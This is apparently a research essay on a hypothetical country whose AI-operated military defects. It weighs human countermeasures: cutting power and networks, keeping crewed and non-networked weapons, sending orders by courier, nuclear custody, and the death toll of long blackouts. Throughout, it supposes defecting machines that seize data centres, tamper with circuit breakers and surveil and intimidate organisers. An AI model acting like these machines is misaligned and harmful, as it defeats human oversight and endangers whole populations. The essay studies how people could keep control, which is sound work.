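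These changes would make jamming less useful after a defection. A defence ministry that expects a foreign enemy to jam its drones has good reason to buy drones that work without a radio link. Each purchase protects the country against that enemy and leaves its own people with fewer ways to stop the drones.

### When Russian units lost Starlink

In early 2026, Russian units in Ukraine suddenly lost a communication system they depended on, a rare test of how such a loss affects an army. They had been using Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, without permission. The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* reports that they had also begun to put Starlink terminals on strike drones, so that pilots could steer the drones live and get round Ukrainian jamming. On 5 February, SpaceX cut off every terminal in the area that was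 not registered in Ukraine.

Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff* reports that Russian infantry assaults fell by 20 to 30 percent after Russian forces lost Starlink. Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres in five days the following week, according to an AFP analysis summarised in Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances* (2026). The Insider judges that losing Starlink greatly slowed the Russian army's decisions and coordination, especially when it was firing at moving targets, though the army could still communicate.

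The cut-off can't explain the whole decline. According to Ukrainian figures cited by The Insider, there were 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, so the fall began before SpaceX acted. On 9 February, the Russian government also began restricting Telegram, a messaging app that its soldiers used to coordinate.

Russia soon found replacements for Starlink. According to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said on 9 February that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites. Russian units also relied more on networks of linked drones. These replacements may have been worse than Starlink, but the most severe disruption seems to have lasted days rather than months.

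Halvia's machines might take longer to recover than the Russian army did, because they have no industry or allies to send them new terminals. But they might switch within seconds to any other links they already had, while the Russian army had to distribute equipment and train people to use it. Even a few days could be enough for crewed units to take control of the data centres, if the people in those units could still talk to one another.

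### Why people may need the links more

After a defection, people would need communications for almost everything they had to do. Ministers would have to find out which units still obeyed, commanders would have to direct crewed units, and engineers would have to agree on which lines to disconnect. People would also need a network to look for escaped copies of the AI. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing such a copy through its internet address, which works only while the copy is connected. Vermeer points out that after an internet shutdown, people would have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

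A self-contained drone needs much less communication. It can keep following its last plan, and it may not need messages to cooperate with other drones. If they all run the same model, each can predict what the others will do. Twenty drones that had lost contact might all fly to the same fuel depot because each predicted that the others would go there.

Even identical machines would coordinate imperfectly without communications. Drones that have seen different things will reach different conclusions, and two of them may waste ammunition on a target that a third has already destroyed. People can also agree on plans in advance and send messages by courier. But a ministry of frightened officials, many of whom have never met the crews they depend on, would probably cope worse with losing communications than identical machines would.

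The Russian government's restrictions on Telegram are a small example of a government cutting links that its own side needed. Russian military bloggers complained that losing Starlink and Telegram at the same time had badly affected coordination at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026).

SpaceX avoided this problem by cutting off only one side. Most Ukrainian users had registered their terminals in time, so the cutoff caused them no serious trouble. It worked because SpaceX cooperated and because the register separated Ukrainian terminals from Russian ones. A register of Halvia's military equipment would list the robots along with everything else the ministry bought, so it would not separate the two sides. The government would need a separate list of equipment that only people use, and a network company whose staff could apply the list without help from the AI. The government could also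 give the crewed units radios and telephone lines that the automated forces never use.

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing ways to split up national networks in an emergency. He also wants automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control that disconnect the network by default if someone tampers with them. That default makes sense when the danger is a runaway process that stops once the links are gone. It could backfire in Halvia, where self-contained drones might tamper with a circuit breaker to stop the government from reaching its own crews.

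How long communications would have to stay cut depends on the aim. A cut meant to stop the ground robots might have to last only until crewed units had taken the checkpoints and data centres, but one meant to stop an AI from copying itself would have to last until people had found every copy, and they might never be sure they had. Gruetzemacher suggests that people could restore electricity but leave networks and personal devices disconnected indefinitely. He expects the AI would probably stay hidden, which would make reconnecting very tempting. Replacing the network equipment and computers would be safer, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the disaster had come close to threatening human survival. Iran's shutdown was far milder because it left a domestic network running, yet officials there admitted that it had deepened the country's economic crisis.

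## Crewed, non-networked and nuclear weapons

Cutting power or communications might stop Halvia's ground robots for a few hours or days. Halvia's crewed units would then have to enter the data centres, take over the checkpoints and deal with the drones still flying. They can do this only if their weapons don't depend on the machines.

### Four tests for a surviving weapon

A weapon survives a defection if it passes four tests:

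1. People can operate it.
2. Nobody can disable it from a distance.
3. Its fuel, parts and ammunition do not pass through AI-run logistics.
4. Trained crews still exist.

A weapon can fail one test and still be useful for a while. A tank whose spare parts are in an automated warehouse can fight until something breaks, but one that needs a signal from a distant server to start can't fight at all. The entries in the table are rough judgements based on how such weapons generally work, and individual models differ.

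| Weapon | Can people operate it? | Is it safe from remote disabling? | Can people supply it? | Are there crews? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people hold the armouries | Many, including police, veterans and hunters |
| Older artillery and armour | Yes | Mostly, unless refitted with networked electronics | Only with human-run depots and trucks | Few, and getting older |
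| Modern crewed aircraft | Only while the software works | Uncertain | Poorly, because they need constant maintenance | Few, and slow to train |
| Submarines | Yes, with a large crew | Mostly, while submerged | For weeks or months, until they need a port | Few, but some are already on board |
| Nuclear weapons | Only if valid orders reach the crew | Depends on the design | They need little resupply, but specialists must maintain them | Few |

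Small arms do best on these tests but can achieve the least. A few hundred people with rifles would struggle to get past armed robots into a data centre, and rifle fire rarely hits a fast drone.

Older artillery can damage a building from many kilometres away, and its crews can aim it with optical sights and printed tables, as they did before computers. Keeping it supplied is harder. A common type of shell weighs about 43 kilograms, so six guns that each fire 100 shells a day use

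$$6 \times 100 \times 43\ \text{kg} \approx 26\ \text{tonnes a day}.$$

If robots load the trucks and software decides where the trucks go, the guns can fire only the shells that are already beside them.

Militaries also tend to fit old weapons with new electronics. A forty-year-old tank with a new digital radio and battlefield display may be less independent than its age suggests, although its crew may be able to switch both off and still drive and shoot. A submarine can spend weeks underwater with little outside contact, so its crew might learn of the defection late. It also can't take over a checkpoint, and the machines may control the port it returns to.

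The number of people who can crew weapons falls slowly. Halvia automated its forces over about fifteen years, so a soldier who left at 20 when the process began is now 35 and could probably relearn the job. In another fifteen years that soldier will be 50, and there might be nobody younger who has ever fired a crewed gun.

Armies may not keep older equipment for long enough to need those crews. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?*, an opinion article, discusses what weapons people would use if they had to fight after their robots had lost. It argues that the American armed forces are unlikely to pay for parallel digital and analogue fleets, and predicts that most of the money will go to autonomous or "optionally manned" vehicles, which can operate with or without a crew. An optionally manned vehicle would be a poor legacy weapon because its software could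 drive it away without its crew.

### Software in crewed weapons

A weapon with a human crew can still depend on software that somebody else can change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined this problem in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report on weapons that the Pentagon was developing. According to the report, software may control functions such as switching a system on and off, aiming a missile, flying an aircraft and maintaining the pilot's oxygen.

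GAO reviewed security tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers with relatively simple tools took control of weapon systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Officials in charge of the weapons still told GAO their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

The report doesn't show what share of American weapons had such flaws. GAO chose the nine programmes whose officials it interviewed, so they are not a representative sample, and engineers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service. But the Pentagon had not tested every programme, and its tests left out some kinds of attacker, so GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

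At least one weapon did better. The journalist Sean Lygaas points to a test in which a system kept out remote users but not insiders. That exception matters in Halvia because an AI that had maintained the army's software and managed its passwords would already be an insider.

These weapons will be around for decades. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) reports GAO's judgement that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of systems designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity. A country that keeps older crewed weapons in reserve in case its AI-operated forces defect could be relying on these vulnerable systems. Even older weapons, with little or no software, would be less vulnerable to cyberattack, but parts for them would be harder to find.

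GAO looked again in 2021 and found progress, including better testing and easier access to experts. But three of the five weapons contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon reported 12,077 cyberattacks between 2015 and 2021, and by March 2024 a programme that invites friendly hackers to test its systems had registered 50,000 vulnerabilities. These totals cover the whole department, including ordinary office computers, and they grow when more people look for flaws. They indicate a large problem but don't measure whether weapons have become easier or harder to take over.

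### What an F-35 pilot depends on

The F-35 fighter, which the United States and many of its allies fly, has a human pilot. One of its main selling points is software that combines data from all its sensors into one picture and can share it with other aircraft. Responsible Statecraft argues that such close connections let a fault in one system spread to the others.

The article's example is an F-35 that crashed in South Carolina in 2023. An electrical fault knocked out the radios, the navigation system, the transponder that identifies the aircraft to others, and the display in the pilot's helmet, and he ejected. The aircraft flew on without him for about 11 minutes. Marine Corps investigators concluded that it had still been flyable and that some backup instruments had been working. The aircraft had enough backups to stay in the air after this fault, but a deliberate attack on the software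 might disable the backups too, and an accident can't show whether it would.

In early 2025, politicians in several European countries worried that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon office that manages the aircraft denied that there was a "kill switch". Critics replied that Washington wouldn't need one, since the aircraft depend on American spare parts, software updates and data files that help them recognise enemy radars. Without that support, an air force's F-35s could be grounded after some weeks or months, even if no one could disable them remotely.

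If Halvia had modern crewed fighters, any already fuelled, armed and serviced on the morning of the defection might manage a few missions. But their pilots would first have to reach them, and armed robots would probably be guarding the airfield.

### Couriers and light signals in Millennium Challenge 2002

Crews with working weapons still need orders, and the machines may intercept any electronic message. Millennium Challenge, a war game that the US armed forces held in the summer of 2002, provides some evidence on this problem. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live exercises involving 13,500 people.

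In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue, with excellent sensors and communications, faced a rogue commander in Red, a fictional country in the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played the commander and assumed that Blue could intercept anything he sent electronically.

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) describes how he gave Blue little to intercept. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights, so pilots did not need their radios. Red's officers used mobile and satellite phones mainly for routine traffic, which they encoded. Van Riper also gave commanders a goal and let them work out how to reach it. This suited people who had known one another for years and could guess what the others would do.

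On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft in Van Riper's planned attack rehearsed it over land, and Blue did not react. Blue had already sent an ultimatum. On 27 July, Van Riper watched more of its ships enter the Gulf and attacked first, with aircraft, boats and missiles. The simulated attack sank sixteen ships, by the usual count. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, reports that the fleet was beaten in ten minutes.

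The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper writes that they reached this figure by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and instructed Red's forces directly, and the staff increasingly scripted the fighting. They told Red to turn on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and scripted the surrender of two islands. Van Riper concluded that nobody should use the later results to judge Blue's methods.

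General William Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, agreed at a press briefing that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the simulation for much of the loss (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The real ships taking part had to stay in approved training lanes near the American coast. The software copied their positions into the simulated Gulf, which put the fleet just off Red's shore instead of over the horizon, where the navy would normally fight. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the systems kept firing at civilian ships and aircraft.

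Kernan also said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The armed forces had lent Kernan transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he could not let simulated chemical weapons delay a real landing. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position.

Kernan's explanation casts serious doubt on the number of ships sunk, but it has less bearing on whether Red could keep its plans secret. Blue could see the aircraft but missed what the rehearsal meant. From 1 August, Blue's simulated sensors also failed to find Van Riper's headquarters. From 5 August, the staff scripted the headquarters' location each day so that Blue could attack it.

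Halvia's crewed units could not copy all of this. Red held its own territory, so its couriers did not have to pass Blue's checkpoints. In Halvia, robots staff the checkpoints and drones may watch the roads. Simulated couriers also don't get lost or change sides unless someone builds that into the model. The exercise is evidence about commanding a force without radios, but it provides little evidence that old weapons can beat new ones, because Red had modern weapons, including cruise missiles and advanced air defences.

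Blue also made a mistake that an AI system might avoid. Its staff assumed that Red would turn to phones once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, because that is what they would have done. According to Van Riper, Blue's own intelligence database described Red's real methods. Although a human staff can overlook such an entry for two weeks, software that reads the whole database might find it on the first day.

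### Finding the way by the stars

A unit that does without radios may also have to do without satellite navigation. By 2006, the US Navy had stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars, because satellites were more accurate and much easier to use. The Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, amid concern that an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system.

A navigator measures the angles between the horizon and several stars, notes the exact time, and uses printed tables to work out the ship's position. The result is usually accurate to within a few kilometres, compared with metres for satellite navigation. That is good enough to cross an ocean, but not to guide a missile to a building.

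The Academy's decision shows that a large navy can revive an old skill while people who know it are still around. The revival required only a few hours of teaching at first, so it is weak evidence that Halvia could quickly retrain gunners and mechanics. On land, crews would more often need paper maps and compasses, which are cheap enough to keep in every vehicle.

### Numbers, speed and surveillance

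Halvia has about 1,000 crewed vehicles, 10,000 drones and 100,000 ground robots. One way to see how much numbers matter is a formula by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who studied air warfare during the First World War. If every unit on each side can see and shoot at the other side, a force's fighting strength is roughly

$$S = e \times N^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $e$ is the effectiveness of each one. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more units.

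With ten times as many units, the drones have 100 times the strength, so each crewed vehicle would have to be 100 times as effective as a drone to make the fight even. There is no evidence that older vehicles would be. If a vehicle and a drone are equally effective and all of them fight at once, the drones win with about 9,950 of their 10,000 left.

The result changes if the drones can't gather. Suppose they are in 100 separate groups of 100, and all the vehicles attack one group at a time. Beating the first group costs about five vehicles. After all 100 groups, the square of the number of vehicles left is

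$$1{,}000^2 - 100 \times 100^2 = 0,$$

so the two sides have just destroyed each other. Splitting up the drones has turned a hopeless fight into a draw. Real battles fit Lanchester's formula poorly, because terrain, surprise and morale all matter, but it does explain why cutting the machines' communications could be worth more to the crewed units than extra guns.

Drones are faster than old armoured vehicles, so crewed units can't chase them across the country and could catch them only if they stayed where they were. Crewed units could instead try to hold the fuel, chargers and workshops that the drones must return to. Denying the drones access to these would require much less speed.

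Speed also affects command. A motorcycle courier averaging 60 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes to deliver an order 100 kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in an hour, and a computer can choose a new plan almost instantly. An order to attack moving drones will often be out of date before it arrives, but an order to attack a data centre won't be, because the building will still be there. Couriers therefore suit a slow plan agreed in advance.

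Blue's commanders in Millennium Challenge did the opposite. Kernan praised a system that kept the commander in touch with more than 400 planners and officers while he was flying, with only about 15 minutes out of contact when he moved to a ship. Such a system makes a staff much faster, but people trained on it may find it hard to act alone when it fails.

Surveillance may be a bigger problem than speed. An AI system that can listen through phones and watch through street cameras doesn't have to guess what people intend. Suppose 400 robots guard four data centres, and crewed units plan to attack one of them. If the plan stays secret, the AI system may have to keep 100 robots at each. If surveillance reveals it, the system can move all 400 to the target, and by Lanchester's formula the attackers face 16 times the strength of 100 robots.

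People therefore need secure channels to keep the machines uncertain. Many governments have rooms shielded from electronic eavesdropping because they have long feared foreign spies. Officials can leave their phones outside, meet there and send the decision by courier. A government could also agree on a few plans in peacetime, store them on paper, and later send only a short message identifying which one to use. This works only if no AI system helped to write the plans.

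Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because fewer people can check the plan. A crew that receives a strange order from an unknown courier may refuse it, and a machine could send a false courier if it had found people willing to help. The long friendships that Van Riper relied on would help with both courier problems, but they take years of serving together to build.

### Who controls a nuclear weapon

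Governments have kept nuclear weapons under human control more deliberately than almost any other weapon. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) discusses what that agreement leaves out. Keating, who wrote the Vox article about Vermeer's paper, had talked to several former heads of the command that runs American nuclear forces, and all were adamant that a human must stay involved in any launch.

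In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers check that the order is genuine, and no single person can carry it out alone. Other nuclear states have their own rules, but all face the same conflict between keeping weapons ready for the legitimate leader's order and keeping them unusable at every other time.

Rules against an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. If crews need a code from the capital and the network that should deliver it has stopped obeying, they can't use the weapon. Each of Britain's missile submarines carries a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter needs no network, but the prime minister has to foresee the situation when writing it, and a defection at home is very different from a foreign attack.

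Human custody also requires human guards. A country could keep people in charge of every launch but let robots patrol the fences around its stored weapons. If those robots defected, they might be unable to fire the weapons but could still stop people from reaching them.

Keating worries mainly about the information that reaches the person deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Armed forces increasingly use AI to identify threats and suggest responses, partly because a president may have 30 minutes or less to react to an attack. Keating asks how much comfort people should take from having a human make the decision if everything that person knows comes from an AI system.

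During the Cold War, people sometimes prevented disaster by doubting their equipment. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of American missiles and did not report it as a real attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that Soviet submarines had launched missiles. He waited a few minutes instead of waking the president, and that warning also turned out to be false. Keating fears that officials may trust AI systems too much to hesitate as Petrov and Brzezinski did.

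In a defection, the government would have to distrust its warning systems from the start. If defecting software also ran the sensors, a report of a foreign attack might be false, and so might a report that there was no attack. Asking a different AI system for advice might not help. Anderson and colleagues discuss recent studies in which language models playing war games tended to recommend nuclear threats or nuclear use sooner than human players did. Nobody knows how such a model would behave as an adviser in a real crisis.

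### What nuclear weapons could destroy

Suppose Halvia had nuclear weapons and its government could still use them. Besides causing a HEMP, it could explode them near the ground to destroy an airbase, a large data centre or a factory, along with whatever is around it. Such an explosion may also reach some underground sites that ordinary bombs can't, although people may be able to cut a buried data centre's power and network lines at the surface instead.

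Nuclear weapons are much less useful against machines that have spread out. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 destroyed about 12 square kilometres of the city. If Halvia's 10,000 drones were spread evenly over its 200,000 square kilometres, there would be one for every 20 square kilometres. An explosion like the one at Hiroshima would then destroy, on average,

$$\frac{12}{20} = 0.6\ \text{drones}.$$

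The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the weapon's explosive yield, so a weapon 100 times as powerful destroys only about 22 times the area. That is about 260 square kilometres, which would contain 13 drones if they were evenly spread. In practice, drones would gather at bases, where one explosion could destroy many more. But crewed artillery might also be able to hit a base, and drones at other bases could leave after the first was destroyed.

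The ground robots are in the cities, where there are about 100 residents for every robot if Halvia has 10 million people. A weapon that destroyed everything in a district would therefore kill roughly 100 people for each robot it destroyed. A government could justify that as defending the population only if nearly everyone would otherwise die.

Nuclear explosions would also hinder Halvia's own crews. A surface explosion leaves radioactive fallout, and robots can keep working where it would sicken or kill people. The crewed units need to enter buildings, guard them and bring in engineers, and fallout could keep them out for days or longer.

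Direct nuclear use might make military sense in a few cases, such as against a remote, heavily protected site that people couldn't reach any other way. Such a case is hard to find in Halvia, where the machines depend on the same cities, roads and fuel depots as everyone else. Nuclear weapons might also work as a threat, but that depends on whether the machines would change their behavior to avoid a loss.

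### Whether armed civilians could resist

Halvia has few crewed units but a large population. Civilians own roughly 85 percent of the world's firearms, according to a 2017 estimate by the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, although ownership varies greatly between countries. Nobody has fought an occupation by autonomous machines, so the case for armed resistance relies on evidence from wars against human armies.

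The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan give some reason for hope, because guerrillas there outlasted much better-armed foreign armies. Resisters know the area, can hide among other people and can choose when to fight. An occupying force has to guard its bases, roads and supplies constantly.

A common military rule of thumb calls for about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents to control a hostile population. Halvia's ground robots come to

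$$\frac{100{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 10\ \text{per 1,000 residents},$$

or half as many. On that measure the robots are too few. But a soldier needs sleep, food and leave, while a robot needs only charging and repair. If one robot can do the work of three soldiers on eight-hour shifts, the force is equivalent to 30 soldiers per 1,000, which is more than enough. The rule comes from experience with people and may not fit machines at all.

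Guerrillas have often won by inflicting losses and expense until the government that sent the army withdrew it. Soldiers' families protested, taxpayers complained, and leaders who had promised a quick victory lost elections. Machines have no families to protest, and losses may not deter them, so resisters may have to destroy the force or cut off its supplies, which is far harder than persuading a government to withdraw it.

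Unarmed resistance faces a similar problem. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because they attract more people and because soldiers and police are less willing to shoot at peaceful crowds. Robots have no friends or relatives in the crowd to make them hold back. Refusing to work doesn't depend on such ties, so it could still succeed where the machines need human technicians, drivers or engineers.

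Surveillance makes any resistance more dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues imagine criminals or hostile states hijacking robots, mainly civilian ones, to stalk people in public, threaten them at home and intimidate leaders and their families. Halvia's defecting forces could do the same. A drone that follows an organiser home may end a local uprising before any fighting starts. If household robots and delivery drones defected too, people could no longer assume that a private house was safe for a meeting.

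Small arms would still have some uses. Soldiers in Ukraine carry shotguns as a last defence against small drones and sometimes hit one. Armed residents could protect a clinic from looters, or guard a water plant to free trained soldiers for other work. These residents would be more effective alongside the crewed units than alone, because those units have heavier weapons and some protection.

Handing out weapons also carries risks that would remain after the machines had stopped. In a city without police, some people would use the guns to rob others or settle old disputes. Some might fight for the machines, out of fear or for a promised reward. A crewed unit arriving in a district would then have to work out which armed people were on its side, possibly without a working phone or radio.

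## The human cost of the destruction

An attack on a remote data centre might kill nobody except the people inside it. A regional blackout or a long network shutdown would harm far more people, because Halvia's 10 million residents depend on the same electricity and communications as its machines. Researchers have measured the deaths in several blackouts, but none was both large and long enough to show what would happen if a whole country lost power for a year and nobody came to help.

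### How losing power and networks kills people

Most deaths in a blackout happen because something that runs on electricity stops. Water supplies can fail within hours. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the 2003 blackout in New York disrupted the pumps that carry drinking water up buildings of more than six floors and stopped the lifts. Once the waterworks' generators run out of fuel, pressure in the pipes falls, dirty water can seep in, and sewage plants release untreated waste into rivers that people may have to drink from.

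People who rely on medical equipment at home may have only until the battery runs out. In New York, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses such equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17 percent, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Kidney patients typically need dialysis three times a week. Other patients come to harm more slowly, as pharmacies close and ambulances take longer to arrive. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists both among the possible reasons why deaths rose in New York in 2003.

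A gas boiler usually needs electricity for its pump and controls, so a home can go cold while the gas is still flowing. People then burn fuel indoors or run a generator too close to a window, and some die of carbon monoxide poisoning or in fires. Such accidents caused four of the eight officially reported deaths in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

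Card terminals and cash machines also stop, so people with money in the bank may be unable to buy anything. Most petrol stations can't pump fuel without electricity, so lorries stop once their tanks are empty, and the generators they supply then run out of fuel too. Food usually runs out last. Households and shops hold enough for days or perhaps weeks, but a city can't feed itself without constant deliveries.

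A network shutdown that leaves the power on would probably kill people more slowly. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control among the functions that now depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption lasting days could halt supply chains. There would still be food in the warehouses and fuel for the lorries, but nobody would know what to send where. He offers no model of this and says nothing comparable has happened. Iran's long shutdown is little guide, because the country's domestic network kept running.

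### Deaths in New York, Texas and Spain

Officials usually count disaster deaths one at a time, by asking doctors or coroners whether the disaster caused each one. They miss many indirect deaths this way, because a doctor who certifies a heart attack may not know that the patient had just climbed twelve flights of stairs. Researchers therefore often estimate excess deaths instead:

$$\text{excess deaths} = \text{deaths that occurred} - \text{deaths expected without the disaster}.$$

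This includes the indirect deaths, but it can't show what killed any particular person. It also depends on a good estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

*Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) used data for 1987 to 2005 to estimate excess deaths during the New York blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003, allowing for the weather, the season and long-term trends. It found that accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The city's official count was six, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012).

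In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas overwhelmed the grid and left millions of people without heating. The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 of them were from exposure to cold, 25 were from existing illnesses that got worse, for example after people lost dialysis or oxygen, and 19 were from carbon monoxide. Another 22 people died on dangerous roads, which would have been icy even without the outage.

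The state health department counted a death only after a medical certifier had confirmed its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). In May 2021, BuzzFeed News reported that the true toll was probably four or five times the official count at the time, 151 (Texas Public Radio, 2022). That would be roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours in mild weather. Using daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. A separate analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but its interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

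The increase also disappears when Konstantinoudis and Riou look at the whole week. One explanation is that the blackout hastened the deaths of very frail people by a few days. Women aged 85 and over made up much of the excess deaths in Spain.

The best evidence that the loss of power itself kills comes from Florida's nursing homes, because homes with and without electricity went through the same hurricane in 2017. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that in the homes that lost power, deaths were roughly 25 percent higher within a week and about 10 percent higher within a month. The effect on the general population is harder to isolate. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found about 11 percent more deaths in the first three days of a blackout near Tokyo, but deaths in the affected districts may already have been rising.

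### Months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its electricity supply. The official death count stood at 64. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) checked that figure in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* by surveying 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths and time without services. By the end of the year, households had gone without electricity for 84 days on average, without water for 68 and without mobile phone coverage for 41.

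The survey gave a death rate 62 percent higher than in the same months of 2016. This meant 4,645 excess deaths across the island by the end of December, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the surveyors recorded only 38 deaths after the hurricane. Each represents more than 300 deaths across the island, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate a lot.

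Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Of all the households surveyed, 14.4 percent could not get medicines and 9.5 percent reported problems with breathing equipment that needed electricity. In the most remote areas, 8.8 percent of households could not reach the emergency services by telephone.

The governor of Puerto Rico commissioned a second estimate. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* compared all registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected from earlier trends. It also allowed for the roughly 8 percent of residents who had left, since a smaller population should have fewer deaths. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a much narrower interval of 2,658 to 3,290 because the study used the full death register instead of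 a sample. A review cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500.

The risk of dying rose everywhere in the first two months and stayed high longest in the poorest areas, according to George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018). The hurricane also damaged roads and homes, so it is impossible to say how many of the people who died would have lived if the power had stayed on.

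| Event | Time without power | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 3 to 4 |
| New York, 2003 | About a day | 90 (Anderson and Bell) | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Hours to days | 246 (official count) | 8 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days on average by the end of 2017 | 2,975 (George Washington University) | 890 |
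| | | 4,645 (Kishore and colleagues) | 1,360 |

### The disputed toll in Iraq

In 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed most of Iraq's generating capacity, and waterworks and sewage plants failed with it. Iraq's case is closer than Puerto Rico's to what Halvia might face, because little help came from outside, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker.

Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed households across Iraq in the summer of 1991 and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992. In their sample of about 16,000 children, mortality among those under five had roughly tripled since the war began, which suggested that more than 46,900 additional children had died by August. The American demographer Beth Daponte published a broader estimate in 1993, based on population data. She concluded that the fighting had directly killed about 3,500 civilians and that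 worse health conditions had afterwards killed 111,000 people, about 30 times as many.

Later work casts doubt on figures of this size. In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared several surveys of Iraqi child mortality, including some done after Saddam Hussein's government fell. They concluded that child mortality had not risen greatly after 1990 and that the government had manipulated an influential 1999 survey to discredit international sanctions. Their criticism mainly concerned the sanctions years, and a survey that averages over several years could miss a sharp rise lasting a few months. But if child deaths rose much less than Ascherio and colleagues found, Daponte's total is probably too high as well.

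Even a reliable total would not show how many people the blackout killed, because Iraq was also under an embargo and its government crushed two uprisings in the spring of 1991. Sick children drank dirty water both because the pumps had no electricity and because the country couldn't import chlorine and spare parts. A defection could also combine a blackout, fighting and a blockade, so Halvia's government could not assume that the blackout would be the only cause of death.

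### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Some Americans who warn about HEMP claim that up to 90 percent of the population would die within a year of losing the national grid. The figure comes from William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which nine in ten Americans are dead a year after an attack. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of the book and asked William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, whether this was realistic.

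Graham answered that it was "in the correct range". He said nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, most of whom didn't produce their own food. He thought a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population. The Commission's 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people might die but didn't give this percentage. Graham and his former Commission colleague Peter Pry repeated the figure in written testimony to Congress in 2017.

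Graham reasons by comparison with the past. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, most of them on farms or in small towns. Today's farmers have better seeds and much more cleared land, and people understand how to prevent many diseases, so the country might support more than 30 million. But few Americans now own a plough horse or know how to work with one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish an upper or lower limit on the population the country could support.

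For 90 percent to die, the grid would also have to stay down almost everywhere for a year, while very little food moved from farms to cities, few people moved from cities to farms, and other countries sent almost no aid. If EPRI is right that recovery from one high-altitude explosion could take about as long as from other large blackouts, a single explosion would not cause such a long outage.

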